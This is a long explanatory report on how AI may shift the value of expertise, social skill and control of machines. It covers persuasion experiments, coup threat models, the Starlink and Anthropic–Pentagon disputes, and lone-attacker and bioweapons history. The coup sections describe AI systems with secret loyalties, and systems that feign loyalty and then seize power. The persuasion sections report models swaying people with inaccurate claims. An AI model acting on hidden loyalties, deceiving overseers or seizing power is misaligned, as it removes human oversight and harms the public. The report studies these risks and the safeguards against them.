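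An extra year of experience became more valuable for people about three years into their careers and less valuable for people about 25 years in. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI supplies the knowledge that people can write down, which makes early practical experience more useful, while some older routines become obsolete. In their account, tacit knowledge gains value. This includes a surgeon's feel for tissue as well as a negotiator's feel for a room, so their results cannot show that social skill in particular is gaining value.

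Employment is not simply shrinking in technical jobs and growing in social ones. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, updated November 2026) estimates each American occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work AI could do, and compares the increase in exposure with changes in employment from early 2023 to the first half of 2026. Total employment did not fall detectably in the occupations where AI had advanced most. But for every 12 points of extra exposure on a 100-point scale, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent. Unemployment among these workers did not rise, so employers probably hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

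Most of the decline came from office work, and customer-service representatives alone accounted for about a quarter of it. Computing and mathematical jobs, where AI's abilities had grown most, accounted for only 2 per cent. In sales, management and law, employment of young people held up better than the growth in exposure to AI would suggest. Customer service is social work, but someone calling about a broken router seldom cares who answers, while a client choosing a lawyer may care a good deal. So far, AI seems to have replaced people more in brief, routine contact with strangers than in work that depends on a relationship, though Dominski and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of AI.

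Investors appear to share Rollert's expectations. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses share prices to infer which occupations the market expects to gain from AI, and finds that they involve a lot of communication, persuasion and coordination. LISER's *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026) analysed 75 million job advertisements from four European countries and found that around 87 per cent asked for social skills. But investors can be wrong, and employers can easily ask for "good communication" in an advertisement, so neither result shows that social skill has become more valuable.

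### Young mathematicians

Mathematics is an unusually good field for seeing how experts are affected when AI makes expertise easy to get, because its results need no laboratory and computers can check them. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the number theorist Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude took about six weeks to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The ordinary Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, follows from it. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would solve that problem together around 2050.

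Shortly before the proof, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of early-career mathematicians. They had planned it for their own department, but it spread, and 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions answered. About 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous few months. Romero (2026) notes in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that only 9 per cent had become more likely to stay. About 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research.

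Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76 per cent of respondents expected AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get, and 7 per cent expected it to make one easier to get. Of those who described how they used AI, 54 per cent had used it to prove particular results and 13 per cent to generate complete proofs. More than half of users disliked working with it. Many seem to feel they have to use it, since about 17 per cent of respondents were paying $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT.

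The respondents were volunteers, and worried mathematicians may have been more likely to answer. They reported what they expected to happen, and most had not decided to leave. But the survey shows that people can feel their expertise losing value well before the loss shows up in wages or job numbers.

It is less clear whether social skill is replacing expertise. Some respondents had stopped talking about unfinished work because a colleague might give the problem to a model and solve it first. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the group was working on and came back with an AI-generated proof. When problems take little effort to solve, people have more reason to hide which ones are worth solving, and this makes trust between colleagues more valuable and harder to keep.

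Mathematics departments may also start to select for different abilities. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that departments judge candidates less by their papers and more by talks, discussion, mentoring and collaborative work. This would favour people who explain things well, but it would still test their mathematics, because a searching discussion is a good way to find out whether someone understands a proof they did not write. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of computer code, and when DeepTech reported it, nobody had yet worked out how the argument works. The people who do will need mathematical skill as well as the patience to explain it to others.

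### Why pay is a poor guide to political power

Pay reflects what an employer gains from a worker and how many other people could do the job. Political power depends much more on how someone ranks against rivals. If everyone in a company becomes better at working together, everyone's output and pay can rise, but if every politician becomes twice as persuasive, there is still only one president. Wage studies also describe fairly ordinary differences, such as being slightly more outgoing than one's colleagues, so they provide little evidence about people who can hold an army together.

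Some powerful people earn little. A union organiser who can close a port may have a smaller salary than the engineer who maintains its cranes. Other powerful people get most of their income from what they own. Leigh expects automation to raise the return on wealth and thinks a few providers of leading AI models could become like toll roads that the whole economy has to use. Engineers' wages could therefore fall while the owners of the technology gained power, even if those owners were not well liked.

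Wages also don't measure the power to destroy. If AI makes a virologist's knowledge easy to get, virologists may earn less, but people who want to misuse that knowledge become more dangerous. Rollert's forecast about careers and status could be right even if lone attackers are no less of a threat.

### Whether machines can persuade

Deming wrote that computers had so far been poor at social interaction because it relies on tacit knowledge. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) describes language models as similarly weak at listening, speaking and social perception but exceptionally strong at mathematics and programming, based on 1,052 model responses to a set of tasks. It adds that future models might close the gap, though experiments on persuasion suggest that existing models have already closed it in written conversation.

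The largest of these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o, shifted agreement by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up a month later, participants who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

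Of the strategies the researchers told the models to use, supplying facts and evidence worked best. Two more sympathetic strategies were moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal stories. Both were less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. Training for persuasion made a small open model, which anyone can download, about as persuasive as the original GPT-4o. If that holds more widely, AI could make this kind of persuasion as cheap as expertise.

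*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, which the 2025 experiments had not done. Skilled persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. Participants chatted by text with a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, without being told which. The table gives the average change in their opinions compared with people who chatted with a model about something non-political.

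| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

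The debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, the best individual in the first two experiments was an estimated 4 points behind the AI. This matters for politics, where a few exceptional people have more influence than the average person. Among participants who had opposed the assigned position, 48 per cent came to support it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on which group that person belonged to.

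The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. Participants were very bad at noticing which persuaders had made things up.

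The experiments show that AI can win a written argument without being more charming than a good debater. Its advantage comes from recalling and arranging information quickly, which is technical skill by this report's definition, used for a social purpose. The advantage might be smaller in speech, because listeners can't take in 294 words a second. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video persuaded people only slightly better than text, so speaking instead of writing may not help human persuaders much.

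### Donations, sympathy and bargaining

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to donate money, since agreeing with a statement costs nothing. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

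Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings measure how well people felt understood, not whether the model read their feelings correctly. They also depend partly on message length. In the earlier experiments, when researchers made the AI reply briefly and slowly, people felt less understood by it even though they found it more human. Human persuaders who said they had relied mostly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

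These experiments did not include bargaining, which is a harder test of social skill. The participants had nothing to trade and could not make a counter-offer. Negotiators have to judge what the other side will accept, and often have to make promises that the other side will believe. A model can draft a promise, but the person or organisation using it has to keep it. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced negotiators, salespeople and politicians might do better than the people they tested.

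### From a changed opinion to lasting loyalty

The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people re-rated their opinions five to ten months after the original conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

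A shift of two points might decide a close referendum, especially if a campaign could talk to millions of people the week before. Ruling requires much more. The autocrat in the earlier example needs 100 supporters who stay with him every year, even when helping him requires sacrifice and rivals keep making them offers. The experiments did not test this kind of loyalty. Each conversation was with a stranger or a model that argued for only one side, and the participants never risked more than £1.

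Researchers have tested changes of opinion thoroughly and small one-off actions to some extent, but they have barely studied loyalty. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations, higher stakes and existing relationships among the open questions. Repeated conversations could favour AI, which never gets tired of talking to the same person, while existing relationships could favour people, because messages from friends can be unusually effective. If every side in a dispute has an equally persuasive model, their arguments may largely cancel out, leaving an advantage to whoever already has people's attention and trust.

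A field experiment could settle most of this. Researchers could take several hundred new branches of a union, a charity or a political party and randomly give each a gifted organiser working alone, a gifted organiser with AI, an awkward organiser with AI, or an AI with no organiser. The members would know who or what was recruiting them. After a year, a rival group would offer them something better, and the researchers would count how many stayed and still turned up for unpaid work.

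If the AI alone kept as many members as the gifted organisers did, Rollert's forecast would be wrong, because machines could both make arguments and win loyalty. It would also be wrong if members wanted a human leader but awkward organisers with AI did as well as gifted ones, because anyone could then use AI to make up for a lack of charm. If gifted organisers kept far more members than awkward ones even when both had the same AI, social skill would still be scarce after expertise had become easy to get.

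## The argument that control of AI will matter more than either skill

If AI could do an expert's reasoning and also carry out the orders that a leader now gives to followers, knowledge and social skill would both lose value, and power would go to whoever controls the machines. This adds a third term to the earlier formula, so that power equals kT + sH + M, where M is the work of machines under a person's command. Suppose M is a million for the head of a large AI company, while k and s are 1, T is 1,000 and H is 100. Ten times as much knowledge would increase that person's power by only about 0.9 per cent, and ten times as much social skill by less than 0.1 per cent. A rival with ten times the ordinary amount of both skills but no machines would have 11,000 units of power, compared with about a million for the head of the company.

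People still have to gain control of the machines, and founders and presidents use both skills to do it. According to this argument, they may need neither skill to keep that control.

### Orwell's rule

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, a magazine article of October 1945, the novelist George Orwell thought the most urgent question about the new weapon was how difficult it was to make. Before Hiroshima, there had been rumours that a "lonely lunatic in a laboratory" might soon blow up civilisation. Orwell gathered from President Truman's remarks that the bomb was so expensive that only three or four countries could build it.

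Orwell proposed, as a general rule with exceptions, that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Tanks, battleships and bombers favour strong states. Muskets, rifles and hand grenades give "claws to the weak", as long as nobody can counter them. He thought the musket made the American and French revolutions possible.

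He predicted from the rule that two or three super-states would divide the world, avoid using the bomb on each other and live in a permanent "cold war", which was close to what happened. He also feared, wrongly, that the bomb would take away all of subject peoples' power to revolt. Dozens of colonies became independent over the next thirty years, and Vietnamese forces outlasted the nuclear-armed United States. The bomb added far more to the power to destroy than to the power to rule, because it cannot police a rebellious city.

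Orwell's rule also leaves out how many people it takes to use a weapon. A battleship is expensive, but it needs a crew of about a thousand. In 1918 German sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle, and their mutiny grew into the revolution that overthrew the Kaiser. Combining cost with the number of willing people gives four cases:

| | Needs many willing people | Needs very few |
|---|---|---|
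| **Cheap to make** | Rifles, which help any large group, including rebels | A home-made germ, which helps a lone attacker |
| **Expensive to make** | Battleships, which help states until the crews mutiny | A fully automated drone army, which helps whoever gives the orders |

Nobody has yet built the weapon in the bottom right-hand corner. It would be expensive, like the weapons Orwell associated with despotism, and it would use robot soldiers, which Arendt thought could free a ruler from needing supporters.

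### Expensive to develop, cheap to use

AI is expensive to develop but can be cheap to use. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Serving each extra customer costs very little. This is typical of a natural monopoly, an industry where one supplier can undercut all the others.

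By Orwell's rule, the high cost of developing AI favours large companies and rich states, but because AI is cheap to use, it also gives ordinary people something like a rifle. However, a gun maker could not switch off a rifle after selling it, while an AI developer can cut off a customer whenever the model runs on the developer's computers. The developer can also keep its best model for itself. A model that people have downloaded is more like a rifle, because the developer cannot take it back.

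Cheap robots could also make both individuals and governments more powerful without making them more equal, because whoever has more money can run more robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. At $1 an hour, someone with $24 a day could run one robot around the clock, while a government with $24 million a day could run a million.

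### How people stop coups

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains military coups using a theory from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to shoot one another, and most want to be on the winning side, so the plotters have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They seize the radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they call the commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone there has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

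Hume described guards who obey because each expects the rest to obey. The same expectation explains how a tenth of an army can carry out a coup against the other nine-tenths, who may all dislike it without knowing that the others do. An executive coup is usually slower. A head of state removes the checks on his own power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela.

A coup can fail at several points because people refuse to help. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, but officials would not work with him, a general strike shut down the city, and he gave up within a week. In August 1991 a Soviet special-forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with them.

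### Coups without supporters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, do without this cooperation.

The most direct route is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader. These systems could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire, officials who might refuse to process an order and workers who might go on strike. A leader might not have to break the law to get them. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that current American law might allow the military to program its robots simply to follow the president's instructions. The people writing the rules might also tell a system to obey both the law and the head of state, without saying which takes priority. After a coup, the leader could replace even his closest allies with AI, so the winning coalition of selectorate theory could shrink to almost nobody.

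AI systems might also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Generals and inspectors who would reject such a system if they knew about its loyalty would have no chance to do so. Thousands of copies of one system could share the same hidden loyalty, whereas a human plotter has to recruit officers one by one. In 2025 Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover. Creating it also took a lot of work by people who might notice what was going on. The danger would grow if AI systems took over most AI research and fewer people were watching.

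Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10 per cent of AI systems secretly served the plotters and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Training military AI to stand aside when the law is unclear might therefore help plotters, even though it sounds cautious.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Courts, opposition parties and rival officials can resist a leader today partly because they have lawyers and strategists about as good as his. They could not keep up if only he had AI far better than any human at strategy, hacking and weapons design. He could also develop weapons without the large human workforce that makes a private army almost impossible to hide. This route could work even if the state's forces used no AI.

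The three can reinforce one another. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the head of a national AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. These systems make later systems secretly loyal to him, and the army buys those later systems. When he disagrees with the president about a foreign conflict, his robots surround the White House.

### Fingers on the button

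Amodei similarly fears that automated armies will leave too few "fingers on the button", because one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He thinks this danger probably deserves substantially more worry than lone attackers do.

He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, which combines advanced AI with an existing surveillance state. Next he lists democracies that lead in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, though he admits this is awkward to say as the head of one. In his view, companies have the models and the expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so many of the steps towards seizing power would be illegal or look very suspicious.

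Amodei argues that rivals with similarly good AI might not keep each other in check, because a country with a small lead might use its AI to build better AI and pull further ahead. Even a stable balance between countries would not protect the people inside them, who would have no comparable AI. He compares this outcome to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the novel in which Orwell later imagined life under the super-states he had described in his 1945 article.

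The Decoder reports that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with the data company Palantir. These interests are a good reason to look closely at any safeguard that would also protect the leading companies from new rivals, though they don't make the argument wrong.

### Safeguards

Most of the proposed safeguards are meant to make refusal possible again. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone create secret loyalties. Under the proposals, no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies would buy from several independent developers. Outside auditors would test models for hidden loyalties, and a company's security rules would apply to its chief executive too.

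Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes giving courts or a legal review panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and banning the use of these weapons inside the United States. He also wants anyone facing legal action by the government to have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. He doubts that governments or companies can safely be given full control of AI.

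The hardest choice is how widely to share dangerous capabilities. Publishing everything would do the most to prevent a monopoly, but it would also arm people who want to cause destruction. As a middle course, Forethought suggests giving access to several auditors, government bodies and political parties, each of which would watch how the others use it. This would work only if these groups stayed independent of one another, and a would-be dictator would attack that independence early.

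A powerful leader might also remove the safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this, but think many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. They add that some safeguards are hard for a leader to remove alone. For example, a government cannot rewrite the terms of service in its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement.

### Weak points in the argument

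The report describes AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. Some of the capabilities it describes have since come closer. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had "scrambled" cybersecurity around the world. But most of Forethought's routes to a military coup, including hacking, also require armies to replace large numbers of soldiers with machines, which they have not yet done.

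Machines also need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and the people who provide these can refuse to do so until robots do all of the work. But automation could make a coup easier long before that point. A ruler who needed one armed man for every hundred thousand people, instead of the one for every thousand or so that Leopold had in the Congo, would have far fewer supporters to keep happy.

A leader also has to be sure that the machines will obey. If developers cannot reliably control AI systems, an army of these systems may be as dangerous to its commander as to everyone else. Forethought considers the possibility that a leader stages a coup with systems that only pretend to be loyal and later seize power themselves. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but an overconfident one could still overthrow a democracy.

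Social skill would probably matter a great deal in preparing such a coup. Someone would have to persuade a parliament to pay for the robots, generals to accept them and a board of directors to give one executive unusual access. Each of them could refuse, though it may be their last chance to do so. The argument is therefore more convincing about how a ruler could stay in power than about how someone would gain it.

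### Musk, Starlink and Ukraine

Ukrainian forces relied heavily on Starlink, a satellite internet network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Starlink is not AI, but it shows what can happen when an army depends on machines that a private owner controls.

Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. According to Fortune (2023), he said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". The best-known account, by his biographer Walter Isaacson, wrongly said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage during the attack. Snopes (2023) explains that Isaacson, CNN and *The Washington Post* later corrected this. Coverage was already unavailable before the attack, but the Ukrainians had believed it was on and asked Musk to activate it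 when they discovered their mistake. Musk said coverage had never been active in the area, while the *Post*'s correction, quoted by The Daily Wire, said he had disabled it earlier.

Events near Kherson may be a stronger example. Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025) carries a Reuters report in which three people familiar with the order said that in late September 2022 Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas Ukraine was trying to recapture. The journalist Liza Brovko, summarizing the report, writes that engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted drones and artillery and upset a plan to encircle Russian troops. If the anonymous sources are right, Musk withdrew a service in the middle of an operation, which goes much further than refusing to extend it.

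In both episodes the owner overruled people who knew more than he did. Ukrainian officers understood the battlefield better than Musk, and SpaceX's engineers knew how to run the satellites. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia* quotes the senior engineer telling colleagues, "We have to do this." Musk did not have to win over any Ukrainians either. He still needed the engineer, who could have refused or resigned, but with an automated network he might not have had to ask anyone.

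His power was also limited to stopping Ukraine from doing something. He could not tell its army what to do, and Russian troops left the city of Kherson that November anyway. A state that depends on one supplier is vulnerable mainly until it finds another.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) describes how the company and the Pentagon fell out. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass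 surveillance.

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or he might use an emergency law to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

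Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August the Northern District of California ruled in its favour, finding that the government had illegally punished it for public criticism. The court noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The vote was two to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation that was already under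 way, so the Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would work when needed. The lawyer Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would agree to rehear it. The September ruling stands until they act.

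The dispute directly tests Forethought's hope that contracts could restrain a government. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms on its own, but it could exclude the company and look for a supplier with fewer conditions. Having several suppliers protects a state against monopoly and secret loyalties but weakens any one supplier's refusal. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic told the court that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. One company's refusal is therefore a weak safeguard unless its competitors also refuse or the law backs it.

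The Pentagon's worry was reasonable in one respect, because an elected government has good reason not to want a private company deciding what its army may do during a war. The reports about Kherson show why. The concern about reliability is less specific to Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. That is true of every large AI model, so it supports caution with all of them more than it supports excluding one.

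Like the atomic scientists, Anthropic's experts did not get the final say over how the government used their work, but they kept more bargaining power. Unlike a finished bomb, an AI model soon falls behind newer ones, so a government that wants the best model has to keep dealing with the people who make it. The California court noted that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model even while they defended calling the company a security risk. Anthropic would lose some of this bargaining power if a more willing competitor caught up.

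The two cases had different outcomes largely because the governments involved differed in their power to punish the owner. Anthropic is an American company with American customers, so the American government could hurt it without using force. Ukraine had no similar power over SpaceX and needed its satellites too much to stop using them. Any government would find it much harder to punish an owner who commanded an army of machines, but no AI company has one.

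## How much harm one person or a small group can do without a large organisation

Nobody acting alone has ever harmed a whole country on the scale that Joy and Bostrom feared, so the evidence on whether it is possible comes from smaller attacks, weapons programmes that went badly, and experiments. Some of the people involved lacked knowledge, either facts or the tacit knowledge that comes with practice. Others lacked materials, or an organisation that could coordinate the work. AI would make lone attackers much more dangerous if the main obstacle is knowledge, but would matter far less if it is materials.

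### A bomb design without a bomb

In May 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began paying three physicists to design an atomic bomb, to find out how easily another country could do it. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown number of the next country to get the bomb. The physicists had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. They could use published information and basic computing help, but no secret information. When they wanted to test part of the design, they described the test on paper, and experienced weapon designers told them what would have happened.

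The physicists finished the design in April 1967, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory's experts apparently judged it credible. The project ended with the design. The physicists had no plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and getting some was not part of the exercise.

The result suggests that three capable people could work out the design of a bomb about twenty years after Hiroshima. It is weaker evidence about whether they could have built one, since machining and assembling the parts also takes practice, and a real team would have had to run its own tests. The wartime atomic project, by contrast, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them built or ran the plants that produced the fissile material. Producing that material therefore required a huge organisation. AI might have saved the three physicists a year or two, but they would still have needed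 a source of plutonium.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara, had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia by the mid-1990s, including some university-trained scientists. Estimates of its wealth run to hundreds of millions of dollars. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried several times to kill people with biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, it never succeeded. In 1993 it released anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo headquarters. Neighbours complained of a foul smell, but nobody fell ill, because the cult had a harmless strain.

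Its chemical attacks did kill people. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against the cult. Eight people eventually died. In March 1995 five members released sarin on Tokyo underground trains. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The police raided the cult's buildings two days later and arrested its leaders over the following weeks. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

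Most of what outsiders know about the cult's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. It drew on extensive interviews, some with members on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Danzig thought practical skill explained the difference between the cult's chemical and biological results. He said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied viruses, but the cult was mostly trying to grow bacteria.

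Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the weapons programmes, but distorted the cult's judgement of how well they were going. Members who believed that their leader was enlightened, and who knew that the cult had murdered dissenters, had good reasons not to tell him that a project was failing.

Aum's record is often cited to show that mass killing is hard even for a rich group. In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh, who had one main accomplice and very little money, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb. Aum was no more lethal with its advanced weapons than these two men were with a simple one. But a truck bomb, unlike a contagious disease, kills only people nearby. Aum is also only one case, and the failure of its biological weapons may have depended on a few people. A group with the same money and a good bacteriologist might have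 done much better, and people fear that AI could provide similar expertise.

### Why even large states found biology difficult

From the 1970s until the early 1990s, the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. It produced weapons, but the government never used them in a major war. The programme had at least one deadly accident. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Senior scientists who defected to the West exposed the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to it in 1992.

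The American and Soviet bioweapons programmes had money and staff, but their work still did not go smoothly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's study of both programmes, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), concluded that gathering the necessary information and expertise was not enough to guarantee success. Her later book of the same title, which draws on interviews with scientists from both programmes, argues that specialised knowledge matters more for bioweapons than for other weapons because living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them. It identifies lack of this knowledge as the greatest barrier.

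Much of that knowledge belonged to teams. According to a review in a scholarly roundtable published by ISSF, a team's management style and mix of skills affect how well tacit knowledge passes between people. The review lists central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy among the Soviet programme's difficulties. Most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the programme's supposedly civilian arm, did not know that they were working on weapons, so they were badly placed to notice what was wrong with the project.

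The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, shows how little written instructions can convey. Staff at another Soviet plant already knew how to make the anthrax weapon that Stepnogorsk was supposed to produce. Stepnogorsk received that plant's documents and some of its experienced staff, but still needed several years to produce the weapon. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, concludes that a militarily useful biological weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure".

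This is strong evidence that a recipe is not enough, but it may overstate the difficulty for a small group. The Soviet army wanted large quantities of a weapon that stored well and worked reliably, whereas a terrorist might settle for something much cruder. Management determined how fast a programme with thousands of people could learn, but it is less clear that it would determine whether three people succeeded, since they would have no central planners to answer to and would all know the project's purpose. Biology has also changed a great deal since 1992, and companies now sell as routine services some work that Soviet scientists had to learn to do themselves.

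### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died, 17 others fell ill, and a Senate office building stayed closed for about three months. The FBI concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him.

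No court tested the case against Ivins, and there are reasons to doubt it. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a settlement of about $5.8 million. In 2011 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax in the letters had come from.

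If the FBI was right, one skilled person killed more people with a biological weapon than Aum had managed with its scientists and its money. This supports the view that knowledge can be worth more than followers. But Ivins had decades of experience with anthrax, and he would have needed no accomplices only because his employer, a large institution, had given him the training, the equipment and the bacteria. If the FBI was wrong, the culprit was still very probably someone with expert training and access to a good laboratory. Neither version is an example of an amateur working from scratch. The death toll stayed low partly because anthrax does not normally pass from one person to another.

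### AI and biology on paper

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with ordinary resources such as a search engine. They have measured it by asking people to answer questions or write plans, and by asking them to do laboratory work.

Early written exercises found little evidence that AI helped. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Experts who used GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts who had only the internet. Among students the gap was 0.25 points. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the same month the research organisation RAND reported that teams using AI models from 2023 wrote attack plans no better than those of teams without AI.

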